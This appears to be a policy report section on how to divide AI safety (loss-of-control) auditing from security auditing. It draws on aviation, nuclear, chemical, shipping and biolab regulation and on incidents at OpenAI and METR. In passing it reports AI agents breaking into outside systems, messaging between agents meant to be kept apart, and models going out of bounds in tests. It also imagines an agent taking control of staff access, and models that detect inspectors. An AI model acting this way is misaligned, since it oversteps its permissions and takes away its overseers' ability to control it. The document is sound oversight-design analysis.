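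Two auditors who never meet can still tend to miss the same faults, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose both find all of the easy half of the faults, and each independently finds 60 per cent of the hard half. Each then finds 80 per cent of all faults, and together they find 92 per cent. If all faults were equally hard to find, two independent auditors who each found 80 per cent would together find 96 per cent.

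The comparison also assumes that a single auditor would find 80 per cent of every kind of fault. An auditor without specialists in one of the two risks would probably miss many more of the faults related to that risk, which makes the case for separate auditors stronger than the five-to-one figure suggests.

### Secrecy and oversight

Auditors who agree on who checks what may still want the developer to do opposite things. To protect secrets from spies, a developer divides them into compartments and gives each employee access only to what the job requires. But someone investigating why a model misbehaved may need its training data, its reasoning and the network records together, and the compartments can block that access.

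After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model. This kept the model from doing more harm and made it harder to steal. But about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on that model, and Wijk and colleagues could not ask it any questions. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

Secrecy also limited what the public learned. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version to protect its intellectual property. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. Apart from cases noted in the report, the investigators did not think the redactions had removed anything important to their conclusions.

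Giving assessors wide access creates its own risks. According to ITPro, the outside assessors now working with OpenAI can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on the task. Much of this would also interest a thief, including the checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. An unauthorised group had already used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview in April 2026. Auditors are also targets, and METR has had two security incidents.

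As a compromise, evaluators can work on the developer's premises and request data instead of searching the systems themselves, as Wijk and colleagues did. This gives a thief fewer copies to look for, but the evaluators depend on the developer to select the evidence. Wijk and colleagues at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received a much broader set of nearly 1,200 only on their third visit, and the additional evidence led them to expand and revise their findings substantially. If OpenAI had not invited them back, they would have published a less accurate report without knowing how much was missing.

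### A joint audit or a written interface

These incidents suggest an argument for a joint audit. One organisation with access to both kinds of evidence could have connected the message board in May with the compromised service in July. It could not have left a fault for another auditor to deal with. It would also have had to weigh secrecy against access for testing, whereas a separate security auditor can recommend locking a model away without having to account for the testing this prevents.

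However, OpenAI was already a single organisation, and its staff did not make the connection. A single auditor with separate network and model teams could miss such a connection too. OpenAI also argues that companies need overlapping, independent controls because any one of them may fail. Its argument is about technical defences, but the same reasoning favours independent auditors for the most important controls.

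OpenAI's plan for its own staff relies largely on written rules that will specify which model behaviour requires escalation, which teams must take part in the response, and who may stop a test. Two auditors could adopt similar rules that list every shared control, name who tests it, and specify what evidence each auditor must pass to the other and how quickly. Anything missing from the list would go to one named auditor by default. Without that default, the rules would cover only problems the auditors had foreseen, and few people would have thought to list messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

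Anthropic took a step in this direction after its misunderstanding with Irregular. It now asks outside testers to verify before every test that the environment is sealed, to state which systems are off limits, and to monitor the model in real time. Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, because models are more likely to go out of bounds when a task has none. An agreement between auditors could be as specific as these rules for testers.

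An interface between the two audits could also reduce the conflict over secrecy, because auditors can often exchange conclusions instead of records. In the Hugging Face case, a security auditor could have checked whether anyone had altered the message board and given the behavioural investigators a signed answer, without showing them how OpenAI protects its systems. This would not work for every question, since someone studying a model's reasoning has to read it.

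The incidents therefore count strongly against using separate auditors who never exchange evidence, but less strongly in favor of using a single auditor. A lead auditor can assign each shared control by contract, while separate auditors would need rules for coordinating their work and someone with the authority to enforce them. An overseer could test either arrangement by planting a fault that spans both audits, such as an agent with a valid login and an unintended route to the internet, and checking whether anyone reports it.

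## How other industries divide safety oversight from security oversight

Most hazardous industries have to guard against both accidents and attacks. Regulators usually call protection against accidents safety and protection against attacks security. Theft of model weights is therefore a security problem, while loss of control is closer to a safety problem because it can happen without an intruder. The match is loose, since a model that conceals its actions is more like a dishonest employee than faulty equipment.

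The table covers seven systems of oversight. Its last column lists which of the four arrangements each system most resembles, inferred from how the system works.

| System | Who checks for accidents | Who checks for attacks | Link between the two | Closest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International aviation | ICAO's safety audit programme | ICAO's security audit programme | Same parent body and shared software | Separate auditors, one overseer |
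| US aviation | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Duty to consult; the FAA can object to some security measures | Separate auditors, separate overseers |
| US nuclear power | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | NRC | Operators check each change for effects on both | Single auditor |
| British civil nuclear sites | Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) | ONR | One regulator with specialists in each field | Single auditor |
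| US chemical plants | Workplace safety and environmental agencies | Until July 2023, the cybersecurity agency CISA | Coordination between agencies | Separate auditors, separate overseers |
| Ships | The flag state or a private body acting for it | Usually the same body | Often a single visit | Single auditor |
| US laboratories with dangerous pathogens | Federal Select Agent Program | The same programme, with staff checks by the FBI | A single inspection | Lead auditor with specialists |

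### Aviation: two audits of the same governments

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations body, sets rules for international flights. It audits governments rather than airlines or airports. Its auditors check whether a country has the laws, inspectors and procedures to make its aviation industry follow the rules. According to ICAO (2025), its safety audit programme, USOAP, began in 1999 and its security audit programme, USAP, began in 2002.

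The safety auditors examine eight areas, including pilot licences, aircraft maintenance standards and accident investigation, but not security. According to ICAO, a country's safety score is the share of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily, so 600 satisfactory answers out of 800 give a score of 75 per cent. The security auditors calculate one score for a government's ability to oversee security and another for its compliance with the security standards.

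An expert group advising ICAO recommended in ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the USOAP CMA* that the safety audit drop any question based only on the security rules. The group argued that unrelated questions make a safety score reflect other abilities and take up governments' and auditors' time. A combined grade for an AI developer would also mix separate abilities. A developer that scored 90 for security and 40 for control of its models would average 65, and a reader who saw only the average would not know which risk to worry about.

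ICAO also discloses more about safety problems than security problems. At the end of 2024, it had nine unresolved "significant safety concerns" in six countries, which it named: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. It also had 24 unresolved security concerns in 11 countries, but did not name them. ICAO explains that publishing security gaps could help attackers plan.

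Total secrecy caused problems too, because a government needs to know if flights are arriving from an airport with poor screening. ICAO kept the results of its first round of security audits confidential and began limited sharing in the second round, which started in 2008. ICAO's *Limited Transparency* describes a system in which other governments see two charts for each audited country. If auditors find an immediate danger and ICAO confirms it, the country has up to 15 days to act. If the danger remains after that, ICAO tells all member governments that there is an unresolved concern but gives no details. An overseer of AI auditors could do something similar, such as telling a developer's major customers that a serious weakness remains unfixed, but not where it is.

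The presence of an adversary also affects how often the security auditors visit. In the training examples in ICAO's *The Universal Security Audit Programme* (2026), a country's priority is the product of three scores:

Priority = threat × vulnerability × traffic

Threat covers dangers such as terrorism and armed conflict, vulnerability includes earlier audit results, and traffic reflects the number of passengers and international flights. A fictional country has scores of 4, 11 and 7, which multiply to a priority of 308 and an audit every three years. Another has scores of 2, 2 and 10, which give it a priority of 40 and an audit every ten years. The first country could improve its airport screening and remain near the top of the list because of a war in a neighboring country.

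The two programmes still share a good deal. They use the same software to plan audits, and the security programme adopted continuous monitoring in 2015, two years after the safety programme. ICAO is looking for more tools and information that the two can share. The line between safety and security is still unclear in places, and *The Last Thing You Need*, from the trade publication AviationPros, complains about this. Running two programmes also means arranging two sets of visits. Between 2022 and 2024, governments asked ICAO to postpone 10 safety activities and 34 security activities.

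### The FAA and the TSA

Before September 2001 a single agency, the FAA, regulated both aviation safety and aviation security in the United States, and security came second to economic concerns. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the FAA focused on congestion and delays, and 78 per cent of respondents to a 1999 survey considered poor maintenance a greater threat than terrorism. After hijackers seized four airliners on 11 September 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The TSA's *Assumption of Civil Aviation Security Functions and Responsibilities* (2002) documents the transfer of the FAA's civil aviation security work, with its staff, property and records, on 17 February 2002.

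Supporters of separate overseers can cite this history as some evidence that a joint body neglects whichever danger seems less urgent. But the FAA had focused largely on delays and costs rather than accidents, and a separate security agency with the same priorities might have neglected terrorism too.

After splitting the work, Congress added several links between the agencies. The U.S. Code's *Transportation Security Administration* section requires the TSA to work with the FAA on anything that may affect aviation safety or airline operations. The TSA must also give "great weight" to the views of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. If the head of the FAA warns that a security measure could make an aircraft less airworthy, the TSA needs the Secretary of Transportation's approval to proceed. The U.S. Code's *Functions of Transportation Security Administration*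 section requires the Department of Homeland Security, which now contains the TSA, to keep an office for consulting the FAA.

A duty to consult is weak if either side can ignore the answer. The airworthiness rule is stronger because it stops the disputed measure and specifies who can settle the dispute. Separate AI auditors would need a similar rule. When a security team wants to lock away a model that has misbehaved, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident, a loss-of-control auditor could have the right to object until someone has saved the evidence needed to study it.

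### The locked cockpit door

The law that created the TSA also required reinforced cockpit doors (Center for Homeland Defense and Security, *Aviation and Transportation Security Act*). Similar doors became standard on airliners around the world. They protect pilots from hijackers but also make it harder to reach a pilot who needs help.

If nobody in an Airbus A320's cockpit responded, a crew member outside could type an emergency code, and the cockpit door would unlock after a short delay. However, a hijacker might force a flight attendant to reveal the code, so a pilot inside could refuse entry and disable the keypad for several minutes. The design therefore covered an unconscious pilot and a hijacker with the code, but not a conscious pilot who wanted to crash the plane.

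On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit, and the co-pilot locked him out and set the autopilot to descend. The captain asked to be let in and then tried to break down the door. About ten minutes into the descent, the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, concluded in 2016 that the co-pilot had acted deliberately and that nobody could enter the cockpit in time because the door was built to resist intruders.

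A similar crash had happened in November 2013, when the captain of a LAM Mozambique Airlines flight locked out his co-pilot and crashed the plane in Namibia, killing 33 people.

Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. When a pilot left, a flight attendant usually stepped in. Many airlines adopted the practice, but in 2016 the agency allowed them to decide whether to keep it after assessing the risks. Germanwings' parent company, Lufthansa, and other German airlines dropped it in 2017. They argued that this remedy for the door's safety problem brought no clear safety benefit and weakened security, because the door was open longer and more often, which could help an attacker in the cabin.

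The more lasting changes concerned pilots' health. The co-pilot had hidden his mental illness from his employer, and the doctors who treated him had not told the aviation authorities. The BEA called for clearer rules on when doctors should put public safety ahead of a patient's privacy. European rules that took effect in 2021 require a psychological assessment before a pilot starts flying for an airline, and give pilots access to peer support. The lock stayed because any reliable way for the crew to override a pilot might also help a hijacker.

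The Germanwings crash, in which the co-pilot used the reinforced cockpit door to lock the captain out, shows how a security measure can defeat safety. It does not settle who should audit safety and security. In the United States, Congress had the FAA rather than the TSA order the stronger doors, so a safety regulator was involved in the design. The mistake was to trust everyone already inside the cockpit. A joint auditor could make the same mistake, but safety and security auditors can both learn to ask what happens if the trusted party becomes the threat.

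An AI developer could accidentally lock out its own staff in a similar way. Suppose it tries to stop employees from stealing the weights by removing nearly all human access to a computing cluster and leaving AI agents to maintain it. A security auditor might approve of the shorter access list. But if an agent then began to act against instructions, staff might need hours to regain access, and the agent might control the system that grants it. An auditor could test for this problem by instructing a cooperative agent to deny staff access, then asking staff to stop it.

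### Nuclear power: checking each change

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends separate review teams for safety and security when a government invites them. Its operational safety teams visit power plants, and another kind of safety mission examines the national regulator. Security reviews, called IPPAS missions, examine how nuclear material and sites are protected. The IAEA normally makes its safety reports public, but security reports stay confidential unless the government decides to release them.

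INSAG-24, guidance published by an IAEA advisory group in 2010, explains why nuclear safety and security need close coordination. The thick concrete building around a reactor keeps radioactive material in after an accident and also resists an attack. But locked gates and entrance searches meant to stop intruders can also delay firefighters and engineers in an emergency. Safety staff also learn by telling one another about mistakes, while security staff try to limit who knows about a weakness. The guidance allows different authorities to oversee safety and security, as long as they coordinate.

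The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees both the safety and the security of nuclear power plants. Its inspectors specialise, and some run mock attacks on the plants, but they all enforce the NRC's rules. A rule it adopted in 2009, 10 CFR 73.58, makes plant operators responsible for spotting conflicts between safety and security. Before an operator changes a plant or its security, it must assess whether the change could harm safety, security or the emergency plan. The rule covers temporary work and new procedures as well as construction.

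Suppose a maintenance team wants to put up scaffolding beside a security fence for two weeks. The scaffolding may be safe for the workers but give an attacker a way over the fence. The operator has to notice this before work begins, tell the people responsible and reduce the risk, perhaps by posting a guard. Likewise, if the security team plans to add a locked gate, the operator has to find out whether staff could still reach an emergency pump in time.

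This approach would suit AI developers because they change their systems far more often than auditors visit. Before blocking all outgoing traffic from a test environment, for example, a developer could check that the monitoring system would still receive the models' reasoning. Before giving evaluators wider access to logs, it could check whether the logs reveal passwords. Auditors could then pick 20 recent changes, read the developer's assessments and look for effects that it missed. They should draw the sample from technical records rather than from a list of completed forms, so that it can include changes that were never assessed.

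### Why Britain joined its nuclear regulators

Britain once regulated nuclear safety and civil nuclear security through different parts of government. Safety inspectors worked for the Health and Safety Executive, while the Office for Civil Nuclear Security belonged to the trade and industry department, which was also responsible for energy policy. In 2007 the government moved the security office into the Executive's nuclear directorate.

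Conflicts between security and safety measures, such as gates and fire exits, were only a small part of the case for the merger. It came during a wider effort to reduce the number of regulators, and it separated security oversight from the department that made energy policy. In 2011 the government turned the directorate into the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which became an independent public corporation in 2014. Ministers wanted a regulator that was clearly independent and could pay enough to attract scarce nuclear specialists.

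Having safety and security regulators in one organisation helped the ONR apply methods from one field to the other. In 2017 it introduced security principles modelled on its safety principles. These set the outcomes an operator must achieve and leave the operator to explain how its arrangements achieve them, rather than prescribing each lock and patrol. An AI developer's risk report works in much the same way, so a regulator used to judging such explanations in one field might find it easier to judge them in the other.

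There is little evidence on whether the merger improved protection. The IAEA has reviewed Britain's safety regulation and its nuclear security on separate missions, so neither kind of review tested the combination. In October 2024 a court fined Sellafield, a large nuclear waste and decommissioning site, £332,500 for cybersecurity failings between 2019 and 2023. The ONR, which brought the case, said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. The prosecution suggests that the ONR had not neglected security in favor of safety, but the failings lasted about four years at one of Britain's most hazardous sites while the ONR was responsible for both.

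A government-appointed taskforce on nuclear regulation reported in November 2025 that the system was slow, overly cautious and divided among too many bodies. It recommended more consolidation, including moving the regulator of defence nuclear safety into the ONR. The taskforce favoured larger, simpler regulators mainly to save money and time, so its report is little help in judging whether joint inspectors find more faults.

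### Chemical plants: a programme that lapsed

A burst tank or a bomb at a chemical plant can poison a town, and different American agencies regulated the two risks. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency enforce rules to prevent accidents. From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security ran a security programme for high-risk plants, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, later took over the programme.

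The programme depended on a law that Congress had to renew, and that law expired on 28 July 2023. CISA could no longer inspect about 3,200 plants, check their workers against the government's list of suspected terrorists, or require the plants to keep their security plans. The accident rules continued because they were based on other laws. CISA said that before the lapse, more than a third of its inspections had found at least one gap in a plant's security.

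Because chemical safety and security were covered by separate laws, the end of one programme did not end the other, but the security programme could also end without a debate about chemical regulation as a whole. Under a joint AI audit law, a single vote could end both audits, though it would probably attract more attention. Separate laws should at least have the same renewal date or none.

Separate regulators can also fail to share information. In April 2013 a fertiliser warehouse in West, Texas, caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people. The company had told state officials that it held up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can also be used in bombs. It had not reported the chemical to the Department of Homeland Security, which therefore did not regulate the site. That August, President Obama ordered the agencies to coordinate and share information.

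The Chemical Safety Board could not determine how the fire began, but the federal agency that investigates arson announced in 2016 that someone had set it deliberately. An agency that acts only on attacks, or only on accidents, would have to wait for investigators to establish the cause, which they may never do. AI incidents can be just as hard to classify at first, so either auditor should be able to begin work before anyone has decided which of them should handle the incident.

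### Ships: separate codes, one visit

The International Maritime Organization, the UN body for shipping, has separate codes for safety management (the ISM Code) and security (the ISPS Code). The safety code became compulsory for many ships in 1998, and the security code followed in 2004 in response to the September 2001 attacks. A ship needs a certificate under each code.

The country where the ship is registered, known as the flag state, is responsible for the certificates. It often delegates the audits to a classification society, a private organisation that also checks whether ships are soundly built. The society can audit both codes during one visit and issue two certificates. A single visit is practical because a cargo ship may have only about 20 crew and spend only a day in port. The officer who shows the auditor the fire equipment may also be the one who controls access to the gangway.

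A ship's security plan stays confidential even when the safety and security visits are combined. Inspectors from a country where the ship calls can examine many safety documents but normally cannot read the security plan. A body that helped write the plan is also not allowed to approve it. One audit team can evidently work with two certificates and two confidentiality rules, so secrecy alone does not require separate teams.

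The shipping rules also require that, if the captain judges that a safety requirement and a security requirement conflict, the captain follow the one needed to keep the ship safe. For instance, a crew might lock doors against pirates but would have to open them if a fire trapped people inside. The captain must then tell the authorities and take temporary security measures. No auditor could settle such a conflict in time, so the rule gives the decision to someone on board.

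### Laboratories: theft and escape in one inspection

American laboratories that keep the most dangerous pathogens, such as anthrax and Ebola, face the two risks most like those at an AI developer. Someone may steal a sample, or the pathogen may escape. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture's animal and plant health service run the Federal Select Agent Program, which oversees both risks.

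A laboratory must have plans for biosafety, security and incidents, and the programme's inspectors examine all three. They check, for example, whether air flows into a laboratory rather than out of it, and who can open the freezers. The FBI screens the people who will have access, because it holds criminal and intelligence records that laboratory inspectors do not. A lead auditor of an AI developer could similarly rely on a government agency to screen staff.

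Inspecting safety and security together does not guarantee that inspectors divide their time sensibly. Experts and laboratory representatives told the Government Accountability Office in 2017 that inspectors spent too much time counting vials and checking inventories, which left less time for other parts of biosafety and security. The experts added that the counts did little to prevent theft, since someone could take a tiny amount from a vial and grow more. Counting the official copies of a model's weights would likewise do little to prevent theft, since someone could make another copy.

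The programme has also missed serious safety failures. In 2015 officials discovered that the army's Dugway Proving Ground had for years shipped live anthrax that its staff believed they had killed. The mistake involved both safety and security, because an unreliable method of killing the bacteria put a dangerous agent in the hands of people without the required safeguards. The inspectors had the authority to examine both, but that did not ensure they would find the fault.

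### What predicts the choice

Secrecy and different adversaries tend to keep safety and security oversight separate. ICAO runs separate programmes partly because it wants to publish safety results and keep security results confidential. Security bodies also need intelligence about attackers, which governments share with few people. This may explain why foreign experts review nuclear security separately from nuclear safety, even where a single national regulator handles both. A government is probably more willing to show its guards' weaknesses to its own cleared inspectors than to foreign experts.

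Shared equipment and staff are a reason to combine safety and security oversight. On a ship or in a laboratory, the same few people operate the same doors, so two oversight teams would repeat much of the work. The two are easier to separate in aviation because passenger screeners and mechanics rarely touch the same equipment, though the cockpit door serves both safety and security.

These arrangements also reflect the circumstances in which they were set up. Several separate security programmes date from the years after September 2001, when governments wanted quick action against terrorism and their safety agencies were busy with other work. Administrative reform was a major reason for Britain's merger. Neither the separate programmes nor the merger followed a trial of which arrangement caught more faults.

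These cases are not controlled comparisons, because the industries differ in technology, laws, money and enemies. An industry's choice of overseer may result from those differences rather than cause better protection. Major attacks are also too rare to compare, and secrecy hides many security failures. The cases are more useful as evidence of what can go wrong at the boundary between safety and security oversight, and which rules have dealt with those problems.

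### Where AI differs

Unlike a reactor or a virus, an AI model may detect an inspector, so a loss-of-control auditor may have to keep some methods secret. If a public report exposes a planted test to a developer's future models, the test may stop working. Different needs for secrecy separate safety from security in aviation and are one of the main reasons for dividing the two. That reason is weaker at an AI developer, where both auditors would have secrets to keep.

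Brundage and colleagues warn that some of an AI audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, so two separate auditors would have to exchange information almost continuously, not just compare reports at the end.

Unusually few companies run the most capable AI models, and the same engineers and computing clusters often serve research, testing and customers. This concentration makes AI developers more like a ship than an airline industry, and it favours joint work on the shared systems. But an auditor at RAND's SL4 needs classified intelligence about state attackers, which a ship's security auditor normally does not. A national regulator with cleared staff could combine safety and security knowledge, as the NRC does, more easily than a private firm or an international body could.

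At an AI developer, the order of priority between safety and security is less clear than on a ship or an aircraft, where safety can usually come first because everyone on board may die if it fails. Shutting down every outside connection may stop a theft in progress but also cut off the staff who supervise the agents. A rule that safety always comes first would let the theft continue, so the auditors would have to agree in advance on who decides and how quickly.

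## Secrets, conflicts of interest and the supply of auditors

An auditor who can settle a conflict between safety and security needs to know a lot about the developer. Hiring a second auditor spreads that knowledge to more people. It also gives the developer another contract to award or withdraw, and takes more experts from a small supply.

### Two security incidents at METR

An auditor that works for several developers collects secrets from all of them. METR (2026) lists model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents among the most sensitive information it handles. It also describes two attempts in 2026 to break into its systems.

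In March a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through a web application that an AI model had written. Visitors were supposed to log in with a Google account, but a flaw in the application silently turned off the login check, so for several days anyone on the internet could use the agents. An attacker found the site and asked an agent for its API key, the code that lets a program use a developer's models. Over three weeks the attacker used the key to run public models, consuming credits worth about $600,000.

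METR took so long to notice partly because its own tests use enormous amounts of computing and often produce strange error messages. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, and METR found no sign that the attacker had gained anything beyond the key.

In May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for flaws and tried to trick staff with fake messages. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left open a way to query unpublished test data through its public website. The database was supposed to cover only public models, but it also held some sensitive output from private ones. METR took this entry point offline after the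 warning, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher later found and reported the flaw. The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR saw no evidence that they had discovered how to exploit it.

As far as METR knows, neither incident exposed a developer's secrets. METR had its outside security firm, Calif, check its findings about the stolen key and search independently for further intrusions. METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public applications from its internal systems and paid Calif for more break-in tests.

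METR already had an outside report on its security before this happened. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers the design of the controls on one of its platforms as of 1 August 2025. Because a Type 1 report covers a single date, it would not reveal that a researcher had put an unsafe application on a personal server seven months later. An overseer that wants to know whether an auditor can keep secrets should therefore ask for checks that span a longer period and include the devices and accounts the auditor's staff actually use.

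The March theft also shows the value of dividing information inside an organisation. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and keeps the most restricted in internal silos. The attacker broke into the server of someone who had no access to the sensitive levels. A single auditor that keeps its network team's information separate from its model team's gets some of the protection that separate auditors would offer. But this separation makes it harder for each team to recognise the other's evidence, and the ability to do so was the main attraction of a single auditor.

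### How much a second auditor exposes

A simple calculation shows how the number of auditors affects the risk to secrets. Suppose each auditor has a 5 per cent chance a year of a breach that exposes everything it holds, and that one auditor's breach does not make another's more likely. The 5 per cent figure is invented for illustration, because nobody has enough data on auditors of AI developers to estimate the real one.

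| Who holds the secrets | Chance of at least one breach | Expected share of secrets lost | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor holds all of them | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Two auditors hold separate halves | 9.75% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Two auditors hold 70% each and together hold all | 9.75% | 6.9% | 0.25% |

If each auditor independently has a 5 per cent chance of a breach, using two auditors instead of one raises the chance of at least one breach from 5 to 9.75 per cent. But if each auditor holds a different half of the secrets, each breach exposes half as much, so the expected loss stays the same.

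The last row is the most realistic, because both auditors need to understand the same access permissions, networks and logs. If each holds 70 per cent of the secrets and together they hold all of them, 40 per cent are in both sets of files. Those secrets leak if either auditor suffers a breach, and the other 60 per cent leak only if one particular auditor does:

Expected loss = 40% × 9.75% + 60% × 5% = 3.9% + 3% = 6.9%

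Calculating the expected loss this way assumes that half of the secrets would do half the harm, which is often wrong. A list of unrepaired weaknesses may be enough for a thief on its own, so giving a copy to a second auditor nearly doubles the chance that it is stolen in a breach. Other secrets are useful only in combination. A description of how a developer trained its model is worth less to a rival who doesn't know which data it used. If each auditor holds only one of the two, a thief has to break into both, and the chance of that is 0.25 per cent.

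A single auditor is also a more attractive target. If that raised its yearly chance of a breach from 5 to 6.9 per cent, it would lose its advantage over two overlapping auditors. An increase that small is plausible when the attacker is a state.

Differences between auditors could matter more than their number. Suppose a large security firm has a 2 per cent chance of a breach and a small group of model evaluators has an 8 per cent chance. If the two overlap as before, the expected loss is still about 6.9 per cent. Giving everything to the security firm cuts it to 2 per cent, and giving everything to the evaluators raises it to 8 per cent. A developer worried about secrets should therefore assess each auditor's defences before considering how many auditors to use.

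Sharing an auditor with other developers adds the risk that one breach could expose several companies. Brundage and colleagues note the concern that information may leak from one client to another. They also see an advantage, because an auditor who has watched one company fix a problem can recognise the same problem at the next.

All of these figures fall if auditors take less information away. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises or on monitored computers. The most sensitive documents could go to a small "clean team" that keeps them from the rest of the auditors. Companies use such teams to inspect a competitor's books before a merger. Researchers have also tested secure hardware that lets an evaluator run tests on a model without either side seeing the other's confidential material. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute took part in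 this work, which has so far used only small systems outside normal use.

If such measures kept nine tenths of the secrets out of each auditor's files, the expected losses in the table would drop to 0.5 and 0.69 per cent. The difference of about a fifth of a percentage point would be too small to decide between one auditor and two. The measures would protect data better than ideas, because a dishonest auditor could still remember what was on the screen.

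### Who pays and who chooses

An auditor may also have reasons to go easy on a developer. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. It quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, who says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

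Refusing fees solves only part of this problem. Donors fund METR, and METR's *Why donate?* describes independent funding as one of the ways it keeps its research accurate. But METR also says that developers have given it access to models and free use of them, and the stolen credits show the scale of that free use. A developer that disliked a report could withhold both when METR prepared the next one. Brundage and colleagues call this an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might lead an evaluator to lose its access, and it applies to charities as much as to firms.

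Rules in other fields treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client provides more than about 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. If all its clients pay the same, a firm needs at least seven to stay within a 15 per cent limit and ten to stay within a 10 per cent limit. An auditor that specialises in loss of control at frontier developers may not find that many, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit might have to be higher. A security firm that also tests banks and hospitals can easily stay within the limit. A developer would therefore tend to have less financial influence over a separate security auditor than over a separate loss-of-control auditor.

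Large firms have a different weakness, because they often sell other services. Suppose a consultancy earns $50 million a year from installing a developer's models at other companies and $1 million from auditing the developer. The partner who signs the audit would have a reason to be lenient, to protect the larger contract. A ban like CMMC's on assessing one's own advice would not cover this case, since the firm has not advised the developer on its controls. Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between auditing and other work, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. If such rules are strict, however, some large firms may decline to audit so that they can keep the consulting work.

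### The dispute over licensed verifiers

Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, wants governments to create a market of licensed verifiers. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the model, in which the government sets safety outcomes and licensed expert organisations compete to check whether AI systems achieve them. Developers that choose to take part get a signal of trustworthiness and more certainty about their legal position. Several laws and bills have since adopted versions of the idea.

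The argument for it begins with what outsiders can't see. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that the public knows about that summer's break-ins by AI agents only because the companies chose to disclose them, and argue that no independent institution would have discovered them otherwise. This overlooks Hugging Face, which announced one of the break-ins before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The point is stronger for Anthropic's incidents, because the victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed them.

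Supporters of the model also argue that government agencies understand AI less well than developers do and change their rules too slowly. Competing verifiers would have a reason to invent better tests. Freedman adds that verifiers could "insulate the facts" from political decisions about what to do with them.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl thinks such a market would reward lenient auditors. His main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate the bundle's safety. If an analyst refused to give the top rating, the bank could take its business to a more compliant agency. The agencies had government approval, as Freedman's verifiers would. But any penalty for an inaccurate rating was years away and unlikely to threaten the agency, whereas a strict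 agency would lose customers at once.

Scholl expects buyers to provide less discipline than Freedman hopes. Someone buying a building wants a strict fire inspection because they could die in a fire. But a company buying an AI service may prefer a developer with a lenient verifier, because the company gets more features sooner and other people bear much of the risk. Scholl is also unconvinced that facts can be insulated from politics. He notes that vaccines have been drawn into political disputes despite good evidence that they are safe.

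An overseer could assign verifiers at random so that developers can't shop for a lenient one. Scholl replies that this would destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. If verifiers get the same amount of work regardless of quality, they have no commercial reason to improve.

That objection is weaker if the overseer can measure quality. It could give more assignments to the verifiers that find more planted faults, so that verifiers compete to find faults instead of to please clients. It could also have a second team repeat some audits with the same access, so that a careless verifier might lose its licence within months. Neither method existed for AI audits when Scholl wrote, and both require an overseer with skilled staff. If governments can recruit such people, they lose part of the reason for relying on private verifiers, although checking a sample of audits takes far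 fewer people than doing every audit.

Companies and governments could also pay evaluators from a shared fund, as Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. The developer could still influence the verdict if it chose the evaluator or controlled access, so a fund works best when someone else chooses the evaluator.

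AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to hire strict auditors. That incentive should work fairly well for common losses, such as a leak of customers' data. It is weaker for a catastrophe that costs far more than the insurer owns, because the insurer can't lose more than it has. Brundage and colleagues similarly expect insurance to help more with risks from the use of AI systems than with the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Insurers may therefore be better suited to paying for security audits than for loss-of-control audits.

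### Does splitting the work help the developer?

Scholl and Freedman disagree about who should control the market for auditors, and neither considers whether a developer gains influence by dealing with two auditors instead of one. There are reasons to expect that it would and reasons to expect that it would not.

A developer with two auditors can drop one and still say it is externally audited. Each auditor also has a smaller contract, which makes it easier to replace. If one asks an awkward question, for example about an agent's login, the developer can reply that the other auditor is responsible for that subject. However, the developer has to persuade two organisations, each with its own reputation to defend, and they may discover inconsistencies in what it tells them if they are allowed to talk to each other.

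Suppose one in five qualified auditors would go easy on a client and the developer can tell which ones. With five candidates for a single audit, the chance that at least one of them is lenient is:

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

If the developer needs a separate auditor for each risk and has five candidates for each job, its chance of finding lenient auditors for both is only 45 per cent (67% × 67%). Splitting the work therefore makes it harder to obtain two lenient reports. But a developer whose only serious weakness is in its monitoring of AI agents needs only a lenient loss-of-control auditor, and its chance of finding one is still 67 per cent.

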